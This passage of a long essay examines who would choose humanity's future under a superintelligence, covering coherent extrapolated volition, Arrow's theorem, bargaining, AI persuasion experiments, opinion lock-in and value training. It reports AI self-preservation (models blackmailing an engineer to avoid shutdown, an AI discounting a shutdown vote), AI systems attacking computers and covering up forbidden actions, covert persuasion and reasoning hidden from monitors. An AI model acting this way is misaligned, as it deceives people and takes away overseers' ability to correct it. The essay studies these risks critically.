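A superintelligence that rules has goals of its own. If those goals came from a mistake in training, no human has chosen the future, even if people live comfortably in it. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that such an AI might let people live well. The paper's example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips and wants the zinc that people produce. If it took everything, people would stop producing, so a patient AI with no rivals would behave like a "rational autocrat" and leave them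 a share. This argument holds only while people's output is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use, which may not last if machines can mine zinc with fewer resources.

People might also appoint such a ruler on purpose. The Effective Altruism Forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity with a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI successors would lack what people care about today. People who handed power to a successor would have chosen who decides, but the successor would then choose society's goals.

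### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known design for an interpreter comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would model the minds of all living people and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would also model them developing together, since people grow up among others. The AI would then act only on the wishes that agree.

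An AI that acts on what people would want if they were the people they wish they were can overrule a firm decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve purely out of hatred, though he says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would predict that Fred would be horrified by the murder if he had outgrown his hatred, so it wouldn't count the murder as something he wants.

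Where people's wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and settled each wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant, wiser selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. If the wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

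He has some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which a better-informed person would not make. He also thinks that hatreds cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. The second reason seems too optimistic, since two people who love everyone can still disagree about whether humanity should abolish death.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for conflicts before he finished the paper. He came to see them as rules that people might want to live under later. He also wanted a strong enough agreement to have the power to rewrite the whole procedure at the start. Otherwise, he thought, a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove, because removing it would require a compromise.

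This leaves minorities exposed. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because it would impose the programmers' own morality on the species, and he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. The programmers could only refuse to go ahead, perhaps by appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome.

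He meant the procedure to be temporary. It might first produce a constitution, a legislature or a quite different AI, and he hoped it would provide "emergency first aid" until people grew wise enough to vote on things directly.

### Letting the machine find the standard

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the idea of giving an AI a method for finding the standard it should follow, instead of writing the standard for it. Coherent extrapolated volition is one such method. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is, according to a 2020 blog summary of a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the AI finds no suitable moral truths, it can fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

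Indirect methods are attractive because people can agree on a method while disagreeing about the answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Both could accept an AI that learned the mass from experiments, though neither would accept one programmed with the other's figure or with a figure in between.

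The comparison is weakest on the point in dispute, because experiments push both physicists towards the same number, while it is unclear whether anything would correct mistaken values in the same way. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes a related point about training AI. Reality "hits back" at a mind with false beliefs because its predictions fail, he argues, but a mind can hold many different sets of goals without being corrected this way.

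Even if there are moral truths, people might not want a machine to act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct moral view, if there is one, would seem weird or even alien to most people. If that view required replacing humans with simpler minds that feel more pleasure, people who had told the AI to do what was right would have authorised something they would have fought to prevent.

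### Yudkowsky's later doubts

Arbital presents coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal aim for a superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. It advises against trying this with their first advanced AI, which should instead do a limited task that removes the immediate danger. Even phrases in the definition, such as "know more", are hard to specify without relying on values, so the builders might first need an AI that understands what people mean.

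In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition "unworkable" on a first try, because what the AI would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach. He thinks the main alternative, an AI that lets people correct it, is only slightly less hopeless. In a note added to the proposal's Arbital page in 2023, he says that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, however long they deliberate. He doubts that people could build such a system, which leaves open whether its answer would be right.

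### Different methods, different answers

An AI could improve a person's judgement in several ways, and the order of the improvements can affect what the person ends up wanting. Imagine a monk who wishes his faith were stronger and also wishes he knew more history. If the AI strengthens his faith first, he may read the history as evidence of God's plan. If it teaches him the history first, he may stop wishing for faith. Both versions of the monk are better informed and closer to what he wanted to be, but they want different futures.

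A reader makes the same point in a comment on Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*. The reader asks whether someone learning about ethics should start with Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy or world history, since whatever they read first will affect how they understand the rest. In the post, Wei Dai argues that humans are too flawed and too easy to manipulate to build or guide powerful AI. He wants a long process of fixing those flaws first, which he distinguishes from a "long reflection" devoted mainly to thinking.

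Philosophers have raised a related problem for theories on which a person's good is whatever her fully informed self would want for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, reports Rosati's argument that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A fully informed self who had vividly imagined every life the person could lead might no longer share her concerns. David Sobel worried that this informed self might even find the person's ordinary life so limited that it would recommend death for her.

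Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004, when he wrote that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results and that he would accept any that made the world a nice place to live. He would also let the programmers try about three definitions if the first ones failed, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. If those definitions led to very different civilisations, whoever picked between them would have made an enormous choice, even though 1.6 bits is a small amount of information.

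MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to whether people would agree after further reflection. People agree that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any aim. They have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres but nearly two miles apart after 100 miles. Even two people who both became convinced utilitarians could disagree about which of countless possible experiences were best, and so about what to fill the galaxies with.

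This objection is strong against asking an interpreter for a detailed plan, but much weaker against asking it to prevent disasters. Almost any reasonable way of improving people's judgement would leave them opposed to their own extermination. Arbital's version of the proposal relies on this. The AI would stop a rogue machine from turning everyone into paperclips, but would let people choose their own pizza toppings. An AI limited to preventing disasters would settle far less of the future, and people would have to decide the rest.

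### Three groups and three futures

Suppose that an AI overcomes all these difficulties and knows exactly what everyone would want on reflection. It still has to combine their wishes. Let there be three groups of equal size, and three possible futures: a world of independent cities (A), a single world democracy (B), and a world in which most people live as digital minds (C). The groups rank them as follows:

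- the first prefers A, then B, then C;
- the second prefers B, then C, then A;
- the third prefers C, then A, then B.

Two groups out of three prefer future A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever future the AI picks, a two-thirds majority would prefer the same alternative. If the AI holds votes in stages, the order determines the result. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. More intelligence doesn't help, because nobody has made a mistake that the AI could correct.

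The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is not limited to majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that takes the rankings of a finite group of two or more people, over three or more options, and turns every possible combination of them into one consistent ranking for society. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher;
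- society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- there is no dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference society adopts whatever the others want.

Majority voting can still avoid cycles despite the theorem. If the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking. The theorem also allows some rules to be better than others. A society can give up one of the conditions, but someone has to decide which one, and a superintelligence that made this decision would be setting policy.

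### Measuring strength of preference

Arrow's rules use only rankings. An AI that could measure how much people cared would have more to work with. Suppose the three groups feel as strongly about the futures as these scores indicate:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Third group | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Total if the third group's scores count double | 20 | 21 | 22 |

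The rankings are the same as before, but B now wins clearly because the first group likes it almost as much as its favourite. The difficulty is in the last row, because C should win if the third group feels everything twice as intensely as the others. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when a rule can use the strength of each person's preferences but cannot compare strengths between people.

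A superintelligence might make such comparisons much better than anyone can now, perhaps by studying brains. But it would need a view about what to compare. A calm person and an excitable one may show very different brain activity over the same loss, and whether the excitable one should get more say is partly a moral question. People who could edit their own minds would also have a reason to make themselves care more.

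### Bargaining

Bargaining avoids these comparisons. John Nash proposed choosing the deal that gives the highest product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies and each values all galaxies equally. If they fought, they would end up with 20 and 40, and the war would ruin the other 40. Nash's rule divides the 40 galaxies saved by peace equally, so the groups get 40 and 60. If the second group then builds better weapons, so that a war would leave them with 10 and 60, the deal becomes 25 and 75. A group gets more under this rule if it would do better in a war, so leaders who expected an AI to use the rule would have a reason to arm before it did.

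A designer could replace the war with a fairer starting point, such as a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Bostrom's "parliamentary model", which Arbital considers as a way to combine people's wishes, originally used such a lottery. Yudkowsky's 2023 note credits Thomas Cederborg with finding the flaw. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and for the other 99%, that hell would be 100 times as bad as their shared idea of heaven would be good. To them, the lottery is worth

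0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% the whole future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that the lottery was a bad starting point. He added that nobody who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, could be trusted to build the system.

### Trade between moral views

The three groups were stuck partly because they had to share one future. If there is enough room, each can have its favourite somewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a majority that wants a familiar kind of utopia and a minority of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People can also trade changes in behaviour, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade.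 If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trades are a more realistic route to a very good future than universal agreement. Superintelligent negotiators could find deals that people would miss and write contracts that nobody could break. Trade also fits Assadi's definition of a chosen future well, since the outcome is a deal the parties prefer to no deal.

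Trade works less well between groups that want the same things for different purposes. Two religions that each want every galaxy for worshipping their own god have little to offer each other, though either might make a deal with environmentalists. A majority could ban something that it hardly cares about but a minority values highly, which would prevent a trade that suited both. If only a few people hold power, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. Animals and future generations can't bargain, so they depend on others caring about them.

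Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless he pays her. Bob is then worse off than if Alice didn't exist, whether or not he pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. Unbreakable contracts might make this worse, because Alice could use one to prove she would carry out her threat.

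### Approval after the fact

A superintelligence could also make the three groups agree by changing what they want. If it persuaded the second and third groups to prefer A, it could give everyone their favourite future. It could do the same with B or C, or with a fourth future that all three groups would have hated before being persuaded, so their satisfaction would be very weak evidence that it had picked a good one.

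People's approval of a future is weak evidence that the AI's goal was good if they would probably approve of a bad future too. Suppose an AI's goal is equally likely to be good or bad. If the AI leaves people's minds alone, they have a 90% chance of approving of the results of a good goal and a 30% chance of approving of the results of a bad one. Their approval then raises the chance that the goal was good from 50% to 75%. If the AI shapes their wishes, those figures might be 99% and 97%, and approval raises the chance only to about 50.5%. Objections would be stronger evidence, because if most people objected despite the shaping, the chance that the goal was good would fall to 25%.

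A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* illustrates the problem with someone trying to find the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. The person keeps accepting helpful hints, but one turns out to be hypnosis and leaves them sincerely believing that the factors are 2 and 2. Anyone can catch this error by multiplying, but someone whose values were changed in the same way may have only their altered judgement to check them with.

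The AI could manipulate people without intending to. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that a system trained to win human approval can also win it by deceiving, corrupting or replacing people. The problem is even worse for minds that don't exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people could design digital minds that enjoyed a life of servitude and never complained. Past movements against oppression relied on objections from the victims, which these minds would never raise.

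Judging a social change only by what people wanted beforehand would be a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many, including most opponents of slavery, would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Requiring their approval would have blocked a real improvement.

How people changed their minds is better evidence than when they did so. Their approval counts for more if they heard from critics, could check the facts and were free to change back. An AI could also leave some communities entirely alone and later ask them what they thought of the others. Coherent extrapolated volition has a partial safeguard of this kind, because it starts from the people alive when the process begins. But if those people had already spent twenty years taking advice from AI systems, the safeguard would preserve any effects the advice had on their views.

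### Competence and authority

Even if a superintelligence knows best, people may not have a duty to obey it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. For example, someone who takes several medicines and wants to avoid a dangerous combination will do so more reliably by obeying a pharmacist than by studying the chemistry. The pharmacist's instruction also replaces the patient's own reasoning, because a patient who treated it as one more opinion to weigh would bring back the errors it was supposed to prevent.

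On this account, authority varies with the subject and the person. A superintelligence might have authority over almost everyone on drug doses and air traffic, but much less on how to live. Raz excluded matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, and choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. Choosing what kind of society to live in may be another, though one person's choice of society affects everyone else in a way that a marriage doesn't.

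On Raz's account, whether a superintelligence has authority also depends on what reasons people have. If some moral truths apply to everyone, it might serve people's reasons even while they object. If people's reasons come only from their own aims, an order to build A would serve the first group far better than the second, and the AI might have authority over only the first.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. His reply to the would-be expert ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. If the proposed ruler were an AI, they could object that one company trained it, or that no exam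 can test for moral wisdom when people dispute the answers.

Estlund thinks people can sometimes be bound by orders they never agreed to follow. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who tells passengers to help the injured has authority even over a passenger who refuses, because refusing is wrong. A supporter of AI rule could claim the same authority for a machine that would cure every disease. But the attendant's authority ends with the emergency, and everyone can see why the orders are necessary. Neither would be true of a permanent AI ruler whose reasoning nobody could follow.

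Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the system he proposed would have "no moral authority" and that he would have no duty to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says his most painful memories are of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. He therefore hoped the system would set a few simple background rules and not manage people's lives. But people who disagreed with the rules would still have to live under them, so the system would have a great deal of power whether or not it had any right to it.

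### The right to overrule

People could accept a superintelligence's decisions while keeping the right to overrule them, but it is unclear how useful that right would be. Suppose the AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, people answer 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the AI will be right in about 89% of those cases. People will gain nothing by consulting the AI if they overrule it whenever they disagree, and the right will make no difference if they never use it.

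But people can't check the 95%. An AI with bad goals could be just as intelligent and have an equally good argument for every decision. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't inspect a much smarter system's plans and see where they lead, because its advantage comes from knowing things they don't. The Last Judge would have the same difficulty. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who are horrified that the future their AI has planned contains no glorious deaths in battle, and who would therefore veto a better world than their own.

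An interpreter might not recognise the right. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander considers whether an AI that already wanted what people want would let them reprogram it. His "second-best answer" is that it would let them only if the best version of them truly wanted it reprogrammed, in which case it would already have reprogrammed itself. Such an AI would treat a vote to shut it down as evidence about what people want, and might conclude that they didn't mean it.

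People can sometimes use a veto well without understanding the reasons for a decision. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can tell when prices have doubled, and they can vote out the government. This works if bad results show up quickly, if voters can undo the damage, and if the government hasn't changed what they count as damage. People could protect these conditions by making a superintelligence act in small, reversible steps and by having AI systems built by rival groups criticise its plans. However, those systems might share its faults if they were trained in similar ways, and some decisions about the long run, such as launching spacecraft that nobody can call back, can't be broken into reversible steps.

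People also need an alternative to a superintelligence before they can safely use a legal right to overrule it. If it had run the farms, hospitals and power stations for fifty years, people who switched it off might starve. To keep a usable veto, they would have to go on training doctors and engineers whom they rarely needed, and accept somewhat worse services while those people practised.

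## Experiments with AI systems, opinions and conventions

A veto over a superintelligence is of little use if the system has already changed what people would object to. Nobody can test this yet because no superintelligence exists, but researchers have measured how much today's chatbots change people's opinions, how groups of AI systems settle on shared conventions, and whether training gives a model values that last.

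### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people recruited online moved these ratings 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

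The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Many then practised against the AI that had beaten them but did not improve significantly. None of the 275 people who tried persuading in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

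The advantage came largely from speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy seemed to matter much less than quantity. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect it. So if someone approves of a policy after talking to an AI, that is poor evidence that they heard good reasons for it.

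The participants above had agreed to a paid conversation with someone who would try to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested hidden persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. Voters from California, Florida and South Dakota first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot that the researchers had built with the usual features. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation that openly argued against their view.

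The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect, although the campaign's effect on the broader measure of opinion was narrowly statistically significant.

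The chatbot had few openings to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But adjusting for people who never received an argument only doubles the effect, to 0.068. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as the rest, but their opinions changed no more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

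Timing may explain part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately but the effect of a covert remark up to eight weeks later. Among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign late openings.

Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company with competitors therefore risks losing customers if it covertly biases its chatbot. A government that ran the only chatbot would not face that risk, and it could argue for its views openly. It could also train the bias into the model, which the experiment didn't test. The results are good evidence that a firm can't covertly change a country's politics by editing a chatbot's instructions, but much weaker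 evidence that a dominant institution with no need to hide its aims would also fail.

### Narrowing opinion by accident

AI might also change people's opinions without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. The users take this as independent support and become more confident, and the next model learns from these users.

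In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The people keep making their own imperfect measurements, and they also hear the AI's estimate, which draws on everyone's beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the truth if

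(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The group goes wrong because its members count their own opinions twice. Someone tells the AI that a bridge is 100 metres long, later hears about the same figure from the AI, and becomes more confident, though part of the answer was her own guess. Above the threshold, this false confidence grows faster than the evidence from new measurements. The earliest guesses then determine the group's answer, much as early draws shape the final mix of colours in Pólya's urn.

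With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. A chatbot with millions of users would need only tiny weights for lock-in, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Suppose the AI gives all its users together a weight of 1. Then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. They could well do so if the AI is right more often than they are, but not simply because it has many users.

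Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop. A hundred copies of a small OpenAI model played members of the public, with opinions taken from Reddit, and another copy played an authority that summarised their views and reported back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. One topic was whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. The average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop can explain why opinions converged, but not why they became extreme, since averaging would have left them near 0.5. The shift may come from how this model writes summaries or plays a trusting listener.

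Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. If the loop exists, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages should start to shrink faster, or grow more slowly, when a newly trained version arrives. They found such a change at all three version changes they had data on. When they followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures showed an effect in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, the range narrowed among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of GPT-3.5.

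This is weak evidence for a loop that entrenches beliefs. People's messages to a chatbot can change because they find new uses for it, even if their beliefs stay the same. The evidence also relies on only three dates, and something else may have changed around the same time. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials, which AI companies could run most easily.

### Helping people agree

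Some researchers have used AI to help people find common ground. In 2024 Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote their view on a political question. One model drafted statements that the group might accept, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election used those rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

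The simulated election needs a rule for combining rankings. Arrow's theorem applies to any such rule, so the designers had to choose which flaws the groups would face.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a larger experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less social bias in tests. The public influenced the rules, but the organisers decided whom to ask and how to merge the proposals, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result.

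Both projects produced texts that most participants could accept, but neither required participants to give anything up. Approving a paragraph is much easier than agreeing on how to divide a disputed province. The obstacles to a deal that Fearon describes, private information and the temptation to break promises later, hardly arose.

An AI mediator could also steer the people it is meant to help. Given how persuasive Hackenburg and colleagues found AI to be, a mediator with a slight bias could push thousands of groups in the same direction without any of them noticing. One safeguard would be to give similar groups mediators from rival developers and compare the agreements the groups reach.

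### Customs among machines

AI systems that negotiate and trade with each other may develop their own customs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a game in pairs. Each copy in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter after about 15 rounds.

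Some letters won much more often than others, so chance alone did not determine the winner. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose each letter about half the time when they had no memory, but populations of them tended to settle on M.

The bias came from how the copies reacted to mixed experiences. A copy that had picked M when its partner picked Q, then Q when its partner picked M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, copies chose Q only 45% of the time, rather than the 85% expected without bias.

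Someone who tests an AGI one copy at a time could miss a bias like this. Finnveden and colleagues propose having copies debate a ruling together, and those copies might lean one way as a group even if each had passed its tests alone. But someone who ran the letter game many times beforehand could forecast the likely winner. An outcome that no player aims at can still be partly predictable, and a designer could use such forecasts to choose between starting conditions.

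Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always picked the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the AI systems, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure comes from a population of 48, which is a single added copy. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any added copies.

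A short memory probably makes such reversals easier. If a quarter of the players are stubborn, about one ordinary copy in ten will have met them in at least three of its last five games. If copies remembered 50 games, fewer than one in ten thousand would have met stubborn players in most of them. AGIs with permanent records might therefore be harder to convert, if they followed the majority of what they remembered. They would also have reasons to care about the outcome of a real dispute, whereas the copies had no reason to prefer one letter to another.

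### Installing values

Founders of a permanent institution would not want their AGIs to pick up values by accident. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to train better values into older versions of Claude. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model can prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

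Kutasov and colleagues also tried training the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations looked much less like the tests than the other examples did, but they worked as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on close imitations of the tests, rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. A model can apparently learn something closer to a principle than a list of forbidden acts, though this depends heavily on how developers train it.

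In a further experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward the behaviour they want. But that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Values survive much more easily when later training reinforces them than when it opposes them, and an AGI that governed for centuries might face both kinds of training.

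Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical final training could adopt different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Founders who inspected only the final stage could therefore be wrong about which values they had instilled.

Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written at the same company nearly seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be right, because the better methods improved results on particular tests, yet Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

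Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to check a model's goals by reading what it writes. The alternative is to examine the model's internal computations, but Lindsey's team is still working out how to do this reliably.

### Agents that run for a long time

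AI systems also have to keep their values while in use. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that many AI agents drift from their goals under pressure from the text that builds up as they work, even though most of the models tested do extremely well in short, single-step tests.

One mundane cause is that an agent working for days produces more text than it can keep in view, so software replaces the older part with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes how this can erase a safety rule. The summary keeps whatever helps with the task, and a rule that nobody has come close to breaking doesn't seem to help. If a rule has a 99.9% chance of surviving each summary and the agent makes one a day, the chance that the agent still has the rule is about 69% after a year and 3% after ten years.

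Engineers can fix this fault by storing the rules separately and restoring them word for word. The fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues want to consult on important rulings are harder to protect, because any briefing they receive might leave out a fact that would have changed their answer.

Nobody yet has a good measure of how far real agents drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in the rate at which teams of agents complete their tasks, but this figure comes from a simulation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may be adapting sensibly, or it may have misunderstood what its commander wants. The people supervising a constitutional AGI would face the same problem, and small misunderstandings would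 have far more time to accumulate.

### From weeks to centuries

Two of the persuasion studies include later measurements. The table also draws on a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot gave some participants a favourable account of social media and others a balanced one.

| Source of persuasion | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
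| Humans, on the same policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| AI, on social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |

The effect on participants' views of social media shrank by 40% in three weeks. At that rate, less than a thousandth of it would have remained after ten months. In the policy experiments, however, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after roughly that long. The comparison is loose because the topics and participants differed, but it suggests that the fading slows down.

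The fading may even stop, in which case one 14-minute conversation could shift someone's opinion by nearly two points for life. If the policy effect instead kept fading at the average rate of the first ten months, about 0.3 points would remain after 20 months and nothing measurable after five years. Both possibilities fit the two existing measurements, but they have very different implications for the next century.

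Across these experiments, effects tended to last when something kept reinforcing them. Letter conventions persisted because every game rewarded copies for using the common letter. The effects of single conversations faded, and agents could lose rules that weren't repeated. A regime that wanted to shape opinion for centuries would therefore probably have to keep talking to people, which it could do through the chatbots that hundreds of millions already use every week.

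The combined effect of repeated conversations is unknown. If each conversation added 12.9 points and the total faded at the average rate in the policy experiments, one conversation a month would eventually move opinion by about 74 points out of 100. Most people start too close to the end of the scale to move that far, so later conversations must add less than the first. We can't tell how much less from the covert experiment, because its remarks were so brief and rare.

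Longer trials could answer that question, but they would still miss much of what happens over centuries. Developers would replace the models many times, and a generation that had never known life without AI would grow up. People who noticed manipulation might switch to rival systems or ban the practice, as some participants' reluctance to keep using a biased chatbot suggests. Most such responses could not begin within an eight-week experiment, yet they would largely determine whether anyone could hold a society's opinions in place for centuries.

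## Ethical arguments for designing society, accepting change or keeping options open

A benevolent government might want to keep people's opinions from changing. If its plan for a better society takes generations to carry out, people may change their minds halfway and abandon it. Karl Popper thought this problem would push even well-meaning planners towards tyranny.

### Popper's case against blueprints

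Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, begins with an argument he expects many readers to accept. An action is rational only if it serves some aim, so people who want to act rationally in politics must apparently decide what the ideal society would be and then plan how to reach it. Popper calls this way of thinking utopianism.

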